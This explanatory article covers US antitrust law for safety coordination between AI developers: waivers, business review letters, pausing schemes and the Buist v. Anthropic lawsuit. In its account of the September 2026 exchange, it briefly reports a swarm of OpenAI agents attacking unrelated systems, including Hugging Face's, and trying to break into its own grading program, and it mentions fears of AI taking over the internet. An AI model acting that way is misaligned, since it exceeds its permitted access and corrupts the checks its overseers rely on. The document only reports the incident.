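# Antitrust waivers for AI safety coordination: what agencies can clear in advance and what a waiver must say

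## What antitrust law forbids and what a waiver would change

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing AI companies hold safety talks, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). The request raised the questions of who can waive antitrust law for a group of competitors and whom the waiver would bind.

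Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, restricts agreements and conduct that reduce competition between businesses. It rests on the belief that companies serve customers best when they compete for them, so courts and officials are suspicious of deals between rivals even when the rivals mean well. They are also suspicious of safety coordination, meaning any joint work or agreement between competing AI developers to reduce the dangers of AI systems, and most suspicious of coordinated delay, where competitors agree to postpone, slow or limit the training or release of their systems. "Waiver" has no fixed meaning in this field. People use it both for a letter in which an official describes the government's present intentions and for an act of Congress that exempts conduct from antitrust law altogether. A company that has only the letter can still lose a lawsuit over the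 conduct it describes.

### The ban on agreements in restraint of trade

The main US antitrust statute is the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890. Section 1 outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. A violation is a felony. A court can fine a corporation up to $100 million, and it can fine an individual up to $1 million and imprison them for up to ten years.

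Read literally, those words would outlaw most commerce. A bakery that promises all its rolls to one café has restrained trade in rolls, because no other café can buy them. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints, and much of antitrust law consists of methods for identifying them.

A plaintiff must first show an agreement, which Nicholas Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) calls the key element of a section 1 case. Section 1 does not cover a developer that decides on its own to stop training a model, because it has not agreed with anyone. Section 2 of the act does cover single companies, but only those that monopolize a market or try to. The plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) includes both a step Anthropic can take alone and one that requires agreement. Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like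 access to its work. The next step, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, needs other companies, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) points out that a company can stop competing by itself, but that assisting a rival presumably takes the rival's consent. Once the two companies put the promise into effect, they might have an agreement to restrict output. Courts can infer an agreement from what companies said and did, even if nobody signed anything, but rivals who merely watch each other and separately reach the same decision have not made one.

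### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

If the only two bakeries in a town agree on the price of a loaf, a court will find the agreement illegal without considering evidence that the price was fair or that both bakeries were close to failing. Lawyers call such agreements per se illegal. They include price-fixing, bid-rigging, and agreements between rivals to divide customers or territories.

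Now suppose the same two bakeries buy a delivery van together because neither can afford one alone. They no longer compete on delivery, but more shops may get fresh bread. A court would apply the rule of reason here, weighing the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. According to a teaching text from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education body, a judge has to start with the harm. The judge must see how the agreement might impair competition before estimating how likely and how large the harm would be and deciding what evidence would settle the matter.

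Courts apply the harsher rule only to a narrow class of practices, those that "would always or almost always tend to restrict competition". The phrase comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *BMI*, as quoted in an FTC speech on agreements between competitors. According to the Federal Judicial Center text, a court that cannot measure harm and benefit in the case before it may rely on the usual balance in similar cases. The rule saves effort but accepts some error, because it would condemn a price-fixing agreement even if it were harmless.

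In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court put agreements to limit output in the same class as price-fixing. Felstead quotes the case for the proposition that courts ordinarily condemn both per se. But the Court applied the rule of reason to the college football restraints, because a sports league cannot offer its product unless the teams agree on some things, and it still found the restraints unlawful. Labeling an agreement an "output restriction" therefore does not by itself settle which test a court will use, but it does put the company at a disadvantage.

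Even under the more lenient test, only benefits to competition count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and the engineers could not challenge that decision for their own trade.

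Specialists disagree about how much that case matters for AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects unsigned answers from antitrust experts. One respondent thought the decision arguably rules out any offsetting of lost competition with gains in safety, and that such balancing is beyond the agencies' remit and expertise. Another thought ordinary rule of reason analysis could handle the present need for legitimate cooperation. The two views are compatible when the cooperation improves what the companies sell, since a safer model is arguably a better product and a court can count that. They conflict when the safety gain comes from competing less, as in coordinated delay.

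### Who can bring a case

Five kinds of authority or plaintiff can act against the same agreement, and none of them needs permission from the others.

The Justice Department can seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, and a judge may grant a temporary one while the case is pending. The department can also prosecute, and it is the only body that can obtain criminal sanctions under the federal antitrust laws, according to the FTC's guide to antitrust enforcement.

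The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares civil enforcement with the Justice Department, and the two consult before either opens an investigation. The FTC often settles through a consent order, in which a company promises to stop a practice without admitting that it broke the law. If the company refuses, the FTC can bring a complaint before its own administrative law judge. The company can appeal to the commissioners, then to a federal appeals court, and then to the Supreme Court. In some circumstances the FTC can also go directly to federal court.

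State attorneys general can sue under federal or state antitrust law. The U.S. Code lets them sue in federal court on behalf of their state's residents, and a state that has bought the product can sue as a customer. Most states also have their own antitrust laws, according to the FTC's fact sheet *The Antitrust Laws*. States keep all these powers even if the federal government decides not to enforce federal law.

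Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits. Under the U.S. Code, anyone injured in "business or property" by an antitrust violation can sue for treble damages, which are three times the loss, plus a reasonable attorney's fee. If a million subscribers each proved that an agreement had cost them $30, the loss would be $30 million and the judgment $90 million before fees. Private plaintiffs can also ask for an injunction, but they cannot sue under the FTC Act, which only the Commission enforces. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

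No clearance or waiver from a US agency or Congress can bind the more than 130 foreign antitrust authorities, each of which applies its own law to effects in its own market. Companies also do not escape US law by making their agreement abroad. The Sherman Act excludes some purely foreign commerce, but it covers conduct with a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on trade inside the United States, and its definition of a "person" includes companies formed under foreign law.

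### Five kinds of protection

The weakest kind of advance clearance is a statement of enforcement intent. A company describes a plan, and an agency says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Justice Department does this in a business review letter and the FTC in an advisory opinion. This indicates how the agency expects to use its discretion but does not change the law.

A safety zone is a class of agreements that an agency says it will ordinarily not challenge, often with a limit on the participants' combined market share. Companies that fit the description need not apply. Writers also use the looser term "safe harbour", which includes protection by statute. A safety zone covers more companies than a letter, but it has no more legal force. The two federal agencies published draft guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the Federal Register (1999) and described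 them as not intended to create any "legally enforceable right or defense". The final version, issued in 2000, helped lawyers advise their clients and influenced company boards. It had little influence on the courts, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), and the agencies withdrew it on 11 December 2024.

Stronger protection requires a statute. Congress can preserve the right to sue but reduce what a plaintiff can win, as it did for joint research in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. According to Felstead, the act secures the rule of reason for qualifying ventures and limits damages to the actual loss. Under that limit, the subscribers in the example above would recover $30 million instead of $90 million. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it offers developers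 who want a coordinated delay the least protection for the part of their plan that would need it most.

A defence goes further, because a company that proves it defeats the claim entirely. But the company still has to appear in court, pay its lawyers and show that it met every condition. The Defense Production Act provides this kind of defence for voluntary agreements, which are industry agreements that the government sponsors, approves and supervises.

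The strongest protection is a full exemption, a statute under which antitrust law does not apply to the described conduct, whoever sues. Felstead's example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under that Act, it "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws" for companies to exchange information about cyber threats or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. An exemption covers only the conduct it describes, so a plaintiff can still argue that what the companies did falls outside it.

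| Protection | Whom it binds | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of enforcement intent | Nobody in law; in practice it restrains the agency that issued it | That agency |
| Safety zone | Nobody in law; in practice it restrains the agencies that published it | Those agencies |
| Reduced damages | Courts and plaintiffs, in suits that the statute covers | Congress |
| Defence | Courts and plaintiffs, once the defendant proves that it met the conditions | Congress; under the Defense Production Act, the government can also end the agreement itself |
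| Full exemption | Courts, agencies and plaintiffs, under every law that the statute names | Congress, or a sunset clause (a provision that ends the rule on a set date unless Congress renews it) |

State antitrust laws are separate from the federal ones. If Congress exempts conduct from federal antitrust law without also displacing state law, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff can still bring much the same case under a state statute.

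Congress could also order developers to stop work whenever a model crosses a set capability threshold. This route falls outside the ranking because it requires no agreement between developers. Felstead argues that it would largely eliminate the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a binding legal duty are not conspiring with one another.

### Can an agency waive antitrust law?

An agency can decline to bring its own case, but it cannot stop anyone else from bringing one. Congress gave the states and injured customers their own right to sue, and only another statute can take that right away.

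Three frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) might agree to hold back a type of model for six months, after obtaining a letter in which the Justice Department says it does not intend to challenge the plan. The letter addresses the worst personal threat to the executives, criminal prosecution, because only the Justice Department can prosecute them under the Sherman Act. The FTC would probably hold back too, since the agencies consult each other, but the letter does not bind it. A state attorney general could still sue on behalf of the state's residents the next day, and a single subscriber could sue on behalf of a class. The judge would then have to decide whether the agreement unreasonably restrained trade. She might find the Justice Department's reasoning persuasive, but she would be free to reject it. If she treated the agreement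 as per se illegal, she would not consider the developers' reasons for it, and the damages would be tripled.

Requests for a "waiver" often fail to distinguish the two powers. AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from liability for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's October 2026 article *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Only Congress could have granted that exemption. The regulators could at most have limited their own enforcement on their own authority.

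Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred agency guidance to an exemption. One explained that guidance is easier to amend or withdraw once it is no longer useful. That benefits the public, since a statute about AI could be out of date within a year or two of its passage. But it also creates a risk for developers, who may have to defend in court, years later, something they did under guidance the agencies have since dropped. According to Felstead, a company's lawyer will ask whether the firm wants to spend years in court, where it could owe three times the loss and face further suits from customers and from states that need not follow Washington's policy.

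How much that exposure matters depends on what the developers plan to do. If they want to compare safety test results, they would have a good chance under the rule of reason anyway, and a letter may be enough to reassure their lawyers. But if they want to coordinate a delay, they could lose without the court considering their reasons, and a letter would not reduce the damages.

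## Which safety coordination needs clearance

Developers can cooperate on safety in many ways besides comparing test results and agreeing to a delay. The table sorts them into five classes, from the lowest legal risk to the highest. No court has yet ruled on safety coordination between AI developers, so the second column is a prediction based on cases in other industries.

| Class | Likely legal test | Fact that would make it worse |
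|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats and vulnerabilities | Rule of reason | The exchange also reveals prices, launch dates or training plans |
| Joint testing and research | Rule of reason | The partners agree to hold a model back until both are satisfied with it |
| Common safety standards | Rule of reason | The standard sets prices or shuts out smaller rivals |
| Joint refusal to deal with a customer or supplier | Either test, depending largely on the group's market power | The target competes with the group and cannot buy elsewhere |
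| Coordinated delay | Probably per se illegal, with an arguable case for the rule of reason | The delay covers models that no test has found dangerous |

### Sharing, testing and standards

A developer might notice thousands of accounts sending its model prompts designed for distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to copy its abilities. Other developers would want to know which accounts these were. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists the data that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, considered useful to share: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. (Hashing turns a prompt into a code, so two companies can check whether they received the same text without showing it to each other.) None of this data reveals the developer's prices or when it will launch its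 next model.

In a 2014 joint statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock" for companies that share cybersecurity information for legitimate reasons. The statement was about cyber threats, but a court would have little reason to treat a warning about a stolen model differently. The danger is that a warning can reveal other information. An engineer who tells a rival about a flaw in an unreleased model also reveals that the model exists and perhaps roughly when it will come out.

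Joint testing can reveal even more about a company's plans to its competitors. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety evaluations on the other's public models. Customers could already use those models, so the tests revealed little about either company's plans. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts the restriction to public models as a possible shortcoming, because deeper cooperation would allow earlier checks. But testing before release would also show each company what its competitor was about to sell. An outside laboratory could remove much of that risk by running the tests and sharing only the safety findings.

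Felstead also lists shared computing power for safety work and models that developers build together only for evaluation. These resemble the two bakeries' delivery van. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises*, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation "contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". A joint project that produces a better test fits that description.

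Courts usually judge common standards under the rule of reason too, but companies can lose that treatment depending on what the standards contain. In Felstead's examples, a well-meant agreement becomes price-fixing when two developers agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, or not to undercut each other, so that both can keep paying for safety research. A standard can also harm competition without mentioning price. If it requires tests that only the largest companies can afford, a startup has grounds to claim that its competitors used the standard to exclude it from the market.

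### Joint refusals to deal

A developer can normally decide on its own to close a suspicious customer's account, but if several developers agree to close that customer's accounts, the customer can accuse them of a group boycott. Developers run the same risk if they agree to stop buying from a cloud provider because it rents computers to a developer they consider reckless.

The Supreme Court once condemned group boycotts fairly readily, but it narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). It declined to presume harm from a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something the member needed to compete. This offers little protection to frontier developers, who may well control something the target of their boycott needs. A good motive may not help them either. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation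 of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, saying that insurers might misread them and deny patients proper care. The Court ruled against the dentists even under the rule of reason.

Distillation is the most likely source of such a case, because the suspected customers are often rival developers. Companies would be safer sharing the evidence and then deciding separately which customers to cut off, without making each other any promises.

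### Coordinated delay

Coordinated delay includes steps that sound much milder than a halt to training but would still have competitors agreeing to keep products from customers. Just Security gives two examples. A developer may release a model with strong hacking abilities only to trusted partners at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Limited release by one developer would do little to slow distillation if a competitor put a comparable model on general sale, so developers might want to agree on it. They might also agree to give the US government longer than the 30 days of voluntary testing that a recent executive order calls for, because a company that waited alone would fall behind its competitors.

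Courts are hard on such agreements because the Supreme Court classed output limits with price-fixing in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about a cap on televised college football games. Its reason was that "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The Court still applied the rule of reason to the football cap, and Felstead finds two possible grounds for such exceptions in the opinion: judges have no experience with the arrangement, or the industry cannot offer its product at all unless competitors agree on some restraints.

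The justices said expressly that their decision did not rest on inexperience, so it helps AI developers little that no judge has tried a case about a safety pause. A footnote added that price and output restrictions are usually dangerous enough to justify the per se rule without a study of the particular industry. The decision rested on the second ground, that colleges cannot play football without agreeing on the size of the field and the number of players. That ground fits AI badly, because every frontier developer can release a model without asking its competitors. Developers could reply that a catastrophe would destroy the market for everyone, so a delay protects the product, but a judge would first have to accept a disputed forecast.

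Courts also use a test between these two, called a "quick look", when someone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that an arrangement would harm customers. The defendants then have to justify the agreement without the plaintiff first proving harm in detail. Developers who escaped per se treatment could easily face a quick look instead.

However the companies got a hearing, they would have to explain the benefit of the delay, and *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes that difficult. The engineers lost under the rule of reason, so the case would still apply to a company that avoided the per se rule. The Court also wrote that an exception for "potentially dangerous goods and services" would be tantamount to repealing the Sherman Act.

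Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind. The harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers, so a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. Although the scale of the possible harm is new, a badly designed bridge can also kill people who did not hire the engineer, and the Court knew that when it rejected the engineers' defence. A developer's lawyer could argue in court that AI is different, but could not sensibly advise a client to rely on that argument.

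### Four versions of a pausing scheme

The risk depends on how the developers arrange the delay. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out the most developed proposal. Frontier models are tested for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops work on similar models, and holds back related research. The other developers are told of the failure and pause their own similar models. All of them investigate the problem and add precautions, and they resume work once the models meet set safety thresholds.

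Alaga and Schuett offered four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

In a voluntary pause, each developer decides for itself whether to stop, under pressure from the public. This carries little antitrust risk because the developers have made no agreement, but they may not pause at all. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

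In the second version, the developers contract with each other to hire an outside tester, to tell each other when a model fails, and to pause until the thresholds are met. Felstead sees considerable risk of per se condemnation because the companies would be promising each other to develop and supply less.

In the third version, a mutual auditor replaces that contract. Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and agrees to stop if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's has. Felstead considers this more defensible, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But a company would still have to take its product off the market because another company's model failed a test.

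Companies that sign separate contracts can also still be found to have agreed with one another. Toys "R" Us made individual arrangements with toy manufacturers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had in effect agreed with one another, because each had gone along on the understanding that its competitors would too. The same reasoning would apply to developers who signed with an auditor only because their rivals were signing.

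In the fourth version a law or regulation requires the pause. The developers then need no agreement and no waiver.

### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

Two developers may both want to slow down but fear that whichever does so alone will lose customers and staff to the other. Neither will stop on a vague assurance, so they need a definite promise, a way for each to check that the other has stopped, and a penalty for cheating. They also need to agree on what starts the pause and who decides when it ends.

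According to Felstead, Anthropic's research institute wrote publicly in 2026 that the company would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The institute thought a real pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

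Companies in a verified pause would have to agree on terms, monitor each other and punish cheating, and a plaintiff's lawyer would look for evidence of much the same things. Price-fixers do them too, but they hide the evidence, so lawyers usually have to reconstruct the agreement from hotel bills and suspicious price changes. A verified pause would produce a signed text, inspection reports and a record of complaints about cheating. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire" of the pausing proposals, because the provisions that make a pause work also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

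Developers can reduce their antitrust risk by separating verification from promises. A company that invites inspectors in and publishes their findings has not agreed to anything with its rivals. But if its published policy is to pause only when its rivals do, a plaintiff can describe the policy as an offer and a rival's matching announcement as acceptance. Something close to this happened in September 2026.

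### The September 2026 exchange

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

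He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not that they should halt. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The third step, after embedded evaluators and coordination between companies in democratic countries, would be for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

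Amodei's request to the government was narrower than his plan. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Officials would not have to take part in the talks, but they would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

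Read strictly, those words cover only conversations. They would protect developers who compared dangerous incidents or discussed what a good standard might contain, but not an actual limit on the rate of progress, which the second step of his plan calls for and which carries most of the legal risk. He also did not specify the kind of waiver, though "issue" suggests an agency letter or guidance, which would not stop a private lawsuit. Anyone who drafts a waiver from this request has to decide first whether it covers only the talks or also any agreement the companies reach.

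Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favorably on the day the essay came out, according to Huamani. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting. Stan dates that remark to two days after the essay. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had begun working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind several weeks earlier.

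President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. In November, Amodei turned to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz lists five of them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), including a speed limit intended to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Congress imposed the limit itself, the developers would not have to agree on one.

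### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

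The plaintiffs' complaint relies on press reports and named executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs present this as a strength, arguing that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They trace the coordination at least to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

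The plaintiffs also use the waiver request as evidence. As Stan describes the complaint, they argue that the companies would not have raised the need for a waiver unless they understood that they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. This argument should worry anyone preparing an application. Knowing that a plan is legally risky does not prove that anyone has agreed to it, but a company is in a much better position if it can show it asked first and waited for the answer.

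They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to Huamani, they accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with a private agreement.

The companies' most obvious defense is that they never agreed to slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that competitors' similar behavior is not enough. The *Buist* plaintiffs have more than similar behavior, because OpenAI has confirmed the talks. But the companies could have spent those weeks discussing test methods or incident reports, and an executive's praise for a rival's essay is not a promise to train fewer models. The public record contains little evidence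 that the companies promised each other to slow down.

The companies can also invoke the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, under which joint efforts to persuade the government do not create antitrust liability. It should cover the waiver request and the July appeal, but it would not cover a private deal the companies made while waiting for a reply.

If the judge finds a plausible agreement, the next issues will be the legal test and then the plaintiffs' loss, which looks like the weakest part of their case. They sued six days after the essay appeared, and six days of a $20-a-month subscription costs about $4. Even if the coordination began in July, they would have to show how much better the products would have been without it. They may do better with the injunction, which requires only a threatened loss.

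No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. An early dismissal would not establish that a coordinated delay is lawful, since the judge could find too little evidence of an agreement. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages and meeting notes, and the companies will have to show what they discussed in those weeks.

### Does legal fear stop useful work?

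Supporters of a waiver say antitrust law already prevents work that everyone should want. Most of their evidence comes from the companies. In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, Anthropic asked for official guidance on safety coordination, saying clarity would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar appeals, and that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their in-house lawyers are a central reason the companies don't collaborate more. It also quotes a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, judged that risk-averse legal teams were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication" between ordinary employees of different companies.

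This is weak evidence. The companies would benefit from an exemption, so they have a reason to describe the law as an obstacle. Outsiders cannot check the off-the-record remarks, and the Institute for Law & AI was predicting what lawyers would do. The *Just Security* article discloses an interest too, since its writers developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject. The article also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. A company that does not want to help its competitors for those reasons could use legal advice as an excuse.

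The evidence may be thin partly because deterrence leaves few records. A busy researcher who expects weeks of legal review may never ask for permission to call a colleague at another company, so there is no refusal on file. But there would also be no refusal on file if the researcher had no interest in calling.

The best evidence that antitrust concerns deter safety coordination is public testimony about distillation, which rivals can use to copy a model. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He testified that antitrust concerns had made members "fairly conservative" even in their talks about detecting distillation, and that they had never talked about ways to stop it. Meserole speaks for the industry, but his account is more believable because each member loses money when a rival copies its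 model. Members therefore have a selfish reason to cooperate, and a lack of interest does not easily explain why they haven't discussed countermeasures.

Developers have, however, coordinated on safety without a waiver. Besides the joint evaluation in 2025, the Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement that year. OpenAI talked to two competitors for weeks in 2026, and Altman said publicly that it did not need to wait for a waiver. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can do more collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests, using several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. Some opponents of an exemption agree that talks can start now. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse but propose a way to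 structure safety talks in the meantime.

Even Just Security says that some sharing of information about AI security risks is "presumably permissible under existing law", and that the problem is uncertainty about enforcement. Lawyers are therefore probably more cautious about the first three classes than the law requires, and a clear statement from the agencies could correct much of that. A joint refusal to deal needs closer advice because the legal risk depends on who the target is. Lawyers have good reason to object to coordinated delay, since four subscribers sued within a week of an essay that proposed it.

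## How to ask an agency for a letter

Developers who want a clear statement from the agencies can ask about their own plan instead of waiting for new guidance. The Justice Department answers such questions in business review letters. It issued more than 150 of them between 1991 and 2021 and then let the program lapse, according to *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. On 8 July 2026 Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general, restarted the program with an "open invitation" to companies. These letters are the weakest kind of waiver, and the department was already offering them when Amodei asked for a waiver two months later.

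### The Justice Department's procedure

The procedure is a short federal regulation, 28 CFR 50.6, set out in the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*. The department's web page for the rule, *28 CFR Section 50.6*, is marked as updated on 22 September 2026, so applicants should check the current wording before relying on an older copy.

Any business can ask for a letter, alone or with others, by writing to the assistant attorney general who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The department may refuse to consider the request. If it answers, its letter covers only the companies that joined in asking. If four developers obtain a letter and a fifth joins their arrangement a year later, the letter does not cover the fifth, even though it is doing the same thing as the others.

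The department considers only proposed conduct, so a letter cannot clear what companies have already done. This could be a problem for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had already been working together for several weeks by mid-September 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). They could still ask about a step they have not yet taken, such as a joint testing program, but they would have to describe the earlier talks if they were relevant.

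Applicants have a duty of "full and true disclosure", so they must give the department all relevant data, complete copies of the operative documents and detailed statements of any related oral understandings. The department can demand more information and will conduct whatever independent investigation it thinks appropriate.

For the two commonest kinds of request, joint ventures and exchanges of information, the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* lists what to send at the outset. Companies planning an exchange should supply:

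- the participants, the purpose of the exchange and the method they will use
- a sample of all the information they will exchange, with details of how recent and how specific it is
- a description of the market, including how companies set prices and which competitors will be left out
- the ten largest customers for the products concerned
- the safeguards that will keep one company's private information from its competitors
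- the draft agreement, and any documents that discuss whether the exchange is legal or how it would affect competition

A joint venture must also describe any limits on how its members may compete with it and identify companies that could enter the market within a year or two. It must supply its members' plans from the past two years for the products it will offer.

Before it applies, a company should read its own files, especially any documents that discuss whether the plan is legal. It can normally withhold its lawyers' advice as privileged, but an email in which two engineers wonder whether the plan breaks antitrust law usually isn't protected.

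The department may say that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan, decline to state its intentions, or say that it will sue if the companies go ahead. The regulation also lets it take any other position it considers appropriate. Companies can rely only on a signed letter, not on encouraging words in a meeting or telephone call. If the department never replies, it remains free to act later.

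If the department replies, it makes the request and its answer public. Within 30 days it adds the supporting information to the public file, which stays open for a year. An applicant can ask for a delay in publishing particular documents, but must specify them, say how long they need to stay private and show good cause, such as harm to the applicant's dealings with customers or competitors. The department decides whether to grant the delay.

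Publication poses an unusual problem for AI safety work because a realistic sample from a vulnerability database may contain instructions for an attack. The regulation allows limits on disclosure based on statutes, executive orders or the national interest. Developers could also avoid most of the problem by submitting samples of flaws they have already fixed.

Applicants can withdraw a request at any time, but the department may keep their documents and use them "for all governmental purposes". If developers ask about a coordinated delay and then withdraw, the federal prosecutors who enforce the Sherman Act can keep the draft agreement.

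### How long an answer takes

The Department of Justice's *Pilot Program Announced to Expedite Business Review Process* (1992) announced a faster track for joint ventures and information exchanges. If companies send everything on the department's list with their request, it will make its best effort to answer within 60 to 90 days, though it calls these times "targets, not deadlines". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, answers generally took three to six months when the program was last active, and the firm doubts that the short-staffed Antitrust Division can match that now.

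The agencies have moved much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven calendar days of receiving all the information they needed, the National Law Review reported. They have made no equivalent promise for AI. Developers would therefore do better to seek clearance for a standing procedure, such as the rules for sharing warnings, than to wait until they have an urgent warning to share.

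The department has little recent practice with ordinary requests. It received fewer than five a year from 2009 to 2019, and it issued nine letters in 2020 largely because of the pandemic. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the agencies to give "prompt (!)" replies on AI safety. Another thought a business review letter suited the issue well but wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

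### FTC advisory opinions

Developers can instead ask the FTC for an advisory opinion under 16 CFR 1.1 to 1.4. They must again describe the course of action they propose, name the companies involved and supply all the material facts. The commissioners answer, where practicable, if the question is substantial or novel and has no clear precedent, or if the subject is of significant public interest. Safety coordination between frontier developers probably meets both tests. FTC staff can answer requests that do not warrant the commissioners' attention.

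The FTC does not answer hypothetical questions. It also ordinarily refuses a request if it or another government body is investigating or litigating substantially the same conduct, or if it could reach an informed view only after extensive investigation or testing. *Buist* would not trigger the rule about pending cases, because the plaintiffs are private consumers. But the FTC could easily refuse a request for a coordinated delay under the rule about testing, because the justification for the delay would rest entirely on a disputed judgment of how dangerous a model is.

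The FTC can withdraw an opinion issued by its commissioners, but it promises not to proceed against a company for what it did in good faith reliance on the opinion, provided the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stopped promptly when told to. Neither an FTC staff opinion nor the Justice Department's regulation offers this protection. Executives worried about prison still need the Justice Department's letter more. The FTC puts requests and its written advice on the public record once the applicant has the answer.

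### What a favorable letter is worth

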